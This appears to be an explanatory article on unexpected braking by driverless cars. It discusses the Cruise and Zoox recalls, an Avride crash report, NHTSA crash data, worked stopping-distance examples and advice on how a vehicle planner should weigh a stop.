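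Braking is a strange response to someone approaching from behind, because it brings them closer. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes of braking when someone is close behind. The software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, for example by expecting a motorcycle to cut in front. The car's sensors could also be less precise when a vehicle or cyclist was very close. Or the software could react to a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to the person behind.

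How hard a car brakes can determine whether it is hit from behind. Suppose a car and a motorcycle 8 m behind it are both doing 10 m/s, and the rider takes 1 s to react and can brake at 6 m/s². If the car brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s², the motorcycle hits it at about 4.9 m/s (11 mph). If the car brakes at 2 m/s², the gap never falls below 6.5 m. The gentler stop takes 25 m instead of about 8 m, so the car must begin it earlier, which is another reason for a planner to prepare for a possible stop before it becomes urgent.

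Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its cars in August 2024, though it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. It had shown the agency data indicating that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. NHTSA still asked for a recall so it could close the investigation, and Cruise agreed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), the official filing, attributes the fix to software updates made during 2023 and the company's later pause in operations.

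The comparison with human drivers doesn't account for whether other road users are nearby when the car brakes. Unexpected braking does little harm on an empty road, but in the three original cases, an approaching road user triggered it. A low overall rate of unexpected braking can still be dangerous if it happens mostly when someone is close behind.

Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to the problem. NHTSA concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. It had examined data on 7,632 hard-braking events, or about 760 for each crash. Some of that braking was necessary, so the ratio does not measure how risky the unnecessary braking was.

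Zoox, another robotaxi company, had a similar problem. In April 2024, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind one of its test cars in San Francisco and moved across behind it. The software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked too hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. NHTSA concluded that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, and that three of them caused injuries. Zoox had already updated its software when it recalled 258 systems in March 2025.

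Unexpected braking is not always a serious hazard. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into sudden braking by Teslas using driver assistance, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The agency added that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect. A Tesla driver can override the braking by pressing the accelerator, whereas passengers in a driverless car have to wait for the software to correct itself.

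### Stopping during a merge in Dallas

*Report 31101-15100*, which Avride filed with NHTSA, describes a collision in Dallas in May 2026. An Avride car was moving from the right lane into the middle lane in the rain when a passenger car began to enter the same lane from the left without signalling. The Avride car stopped to avoid it, and the collision happened further back in the queue.

The vehicles behind also stopped, including a second Avride car and two passenger cars. One of the passenger cars hit the back of the second Avride car. The driver who had moved into the middle lane left the scene. The report lists no injuries, and damage only to the second Avride car. NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, its guide to the crash data, that such reports may be incomplete or unverified.

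*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains how one sudden stop can cause a collision several vehicles back. Each driver reacts a little after the one ahead, and the delays add up, so a later driver may not stop in time even if the first one does.

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 10 m/s with 7 m gaps, and each driver takes 1 s to react. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the second has to brake at 5.3 m/s², the third at 7.7 m/s² and the fourth at 14 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. On a wet road, even the third might not stop in time. A planner that checks only the vehicle directly behind would miss this danger.

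The Avride car might not have needed to stop. If two cars side by side in the outer lanes of a three-lane road both drift towards the middle at 1 m/s, they touch after about 2.6 s. If one starts to slow at 2 m/s² after 0.3 s, it falls about 5 m behind the other in that time, roughly its own length. From 10 m/s, it would still be moving at 5.5 m/s. It could also straighten up before leaving its lane. Avride's report does not give the speeds or distances, so it is unclear whether the car had time to do either.

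The stop may still have been reasonable, because it avoided one collision and the other was minor. Being hit from behind also does not prove that a car braked badly. In June 2026, another Avride car in Dallas was slowing for an ordinary right turn in the rain when a pickup behind it failed to stop (Avride, *Report 31101-15555*).

### Are automated cars hit from behind more often?

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis by NHTSA staff, examined 446 rear-end crashes involving automated cars and found that the automated car was in front in 97% of them. Of the driverless cars that other vehicles hit from behind, 78% had stopped, 13% were moving at a lower constant speed and 9% were slowing down. The most common reason for stopping or slowing was a red light.

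Most of these crashes therefore do not look like failed fallbacks. But a car that brakes suddenly to a stop just before impact also counts as stopped, so the share involving sudden braking could be higher than 9%.

The high proportion also does not mean that other vehicles hit these cars unusually often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways, using crashes that people would normally report to the police. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 0.04 times per million miles, 91% less often than human drivers did.

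The first result is uncertain because it rests on only 13 Waymo crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 65% lower rate to a 3% higher one. ScienceBlog reports that a separate study of 56.7 million miles found a slight increase in such crashes in Phoenix. The evidence does not show that Waymo's cars have a general problem with being hit from behind. It is of little use for judging Cruise, because Teoh and colleagues had no mileage figures for other companies.

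Crashes at junctions show a clearer difference. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the crashes of driverless cars from several companies with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The table shows how often the automated car had stopped by impact, compared with a human-driven car in the same position.

| Type of crash | Driverless cars stationary | Human-driven cars stationary |
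|---|---|---|
| One vehicle turns into another's path | 42% | 5% |
| Vehicles cross while both going straight | 20% | 0.4% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 65% | 6% |
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |

The pattern at junctions could mean that automated cars often stop in other people's paths, as Cruise's did, or that they more often wait in the right place and someone else drives into them. The figures don't include where each car stopped, so we can't tell these explanations apart. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, like Cruise's, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

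Jang considers whether abrupt braking might lead other drivers to hit automated cars from behind more often, and finds no sign of it because automated cars in rear-end crashes were not stopped unusually often. This is a weak test, because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when someone hits it, and the table does not separate sudden stops from long waits at red lights.

### What a planner should check before it stops

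Before a planner relies on a stop, it should calculate where the whole car, including its rear, will come to rest. In the left-turn example, the car's front had already left the danger area. The planner should also test the stop against every path that nearby road users might plausibly take, even if it assigns one a much higher probability than the others.

The car should then choose how hard to brake according to who is behind. If a child runs into the road, the car should brake as hard as it can, because a rear-end collision may be the lesser harm. A doubtful prediction about a motorcycle approaching from behind does not justify braking that hard.

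The risk also depends on how long the car stays stopped. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour use a lane, and one driver in 1,000 fails to avoid a stationary car. The chance of a collision is about 1% if the car stands there for a minute and about 45% if it stays for an hour. A stop that is acceptable while another car passes may therefore be unacceptable if the software cannot get the car moving again by itself.

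The Drive's *Self-Driving Cruise Taxi Crashes With Passengers On Board* mentions groups of Cruise cars blocking streets in San Francisco. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it warned that immobilised cars could strand passengers in traffic lanes or junctions, delay emergency vehicles and push other drivers into oncoming lanes. It later concluded that the danger depended heavily on where the car stood and whether its hazard lights made it easy to notice. None of the incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or injury.

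Finally, the planner should keep checking the prediction that triggered the stop and release the brakes if that prediction proves wrong. In the motorcycle example, if the car brakes at 6 m/s² for only half a second and then holds its speed, the motorcycle never gets closer than about 5 m.

In the left-turn example, a car that releases its brakes after 0.3 s of braking and then accelerates at 2 m/s² clears the lane about 1.3 s after the decision to brake. If it stops completely before moving off, it takes about 2.6 s. In the extra 1.3 s, a car approaching at 40 mph covers 23 m.
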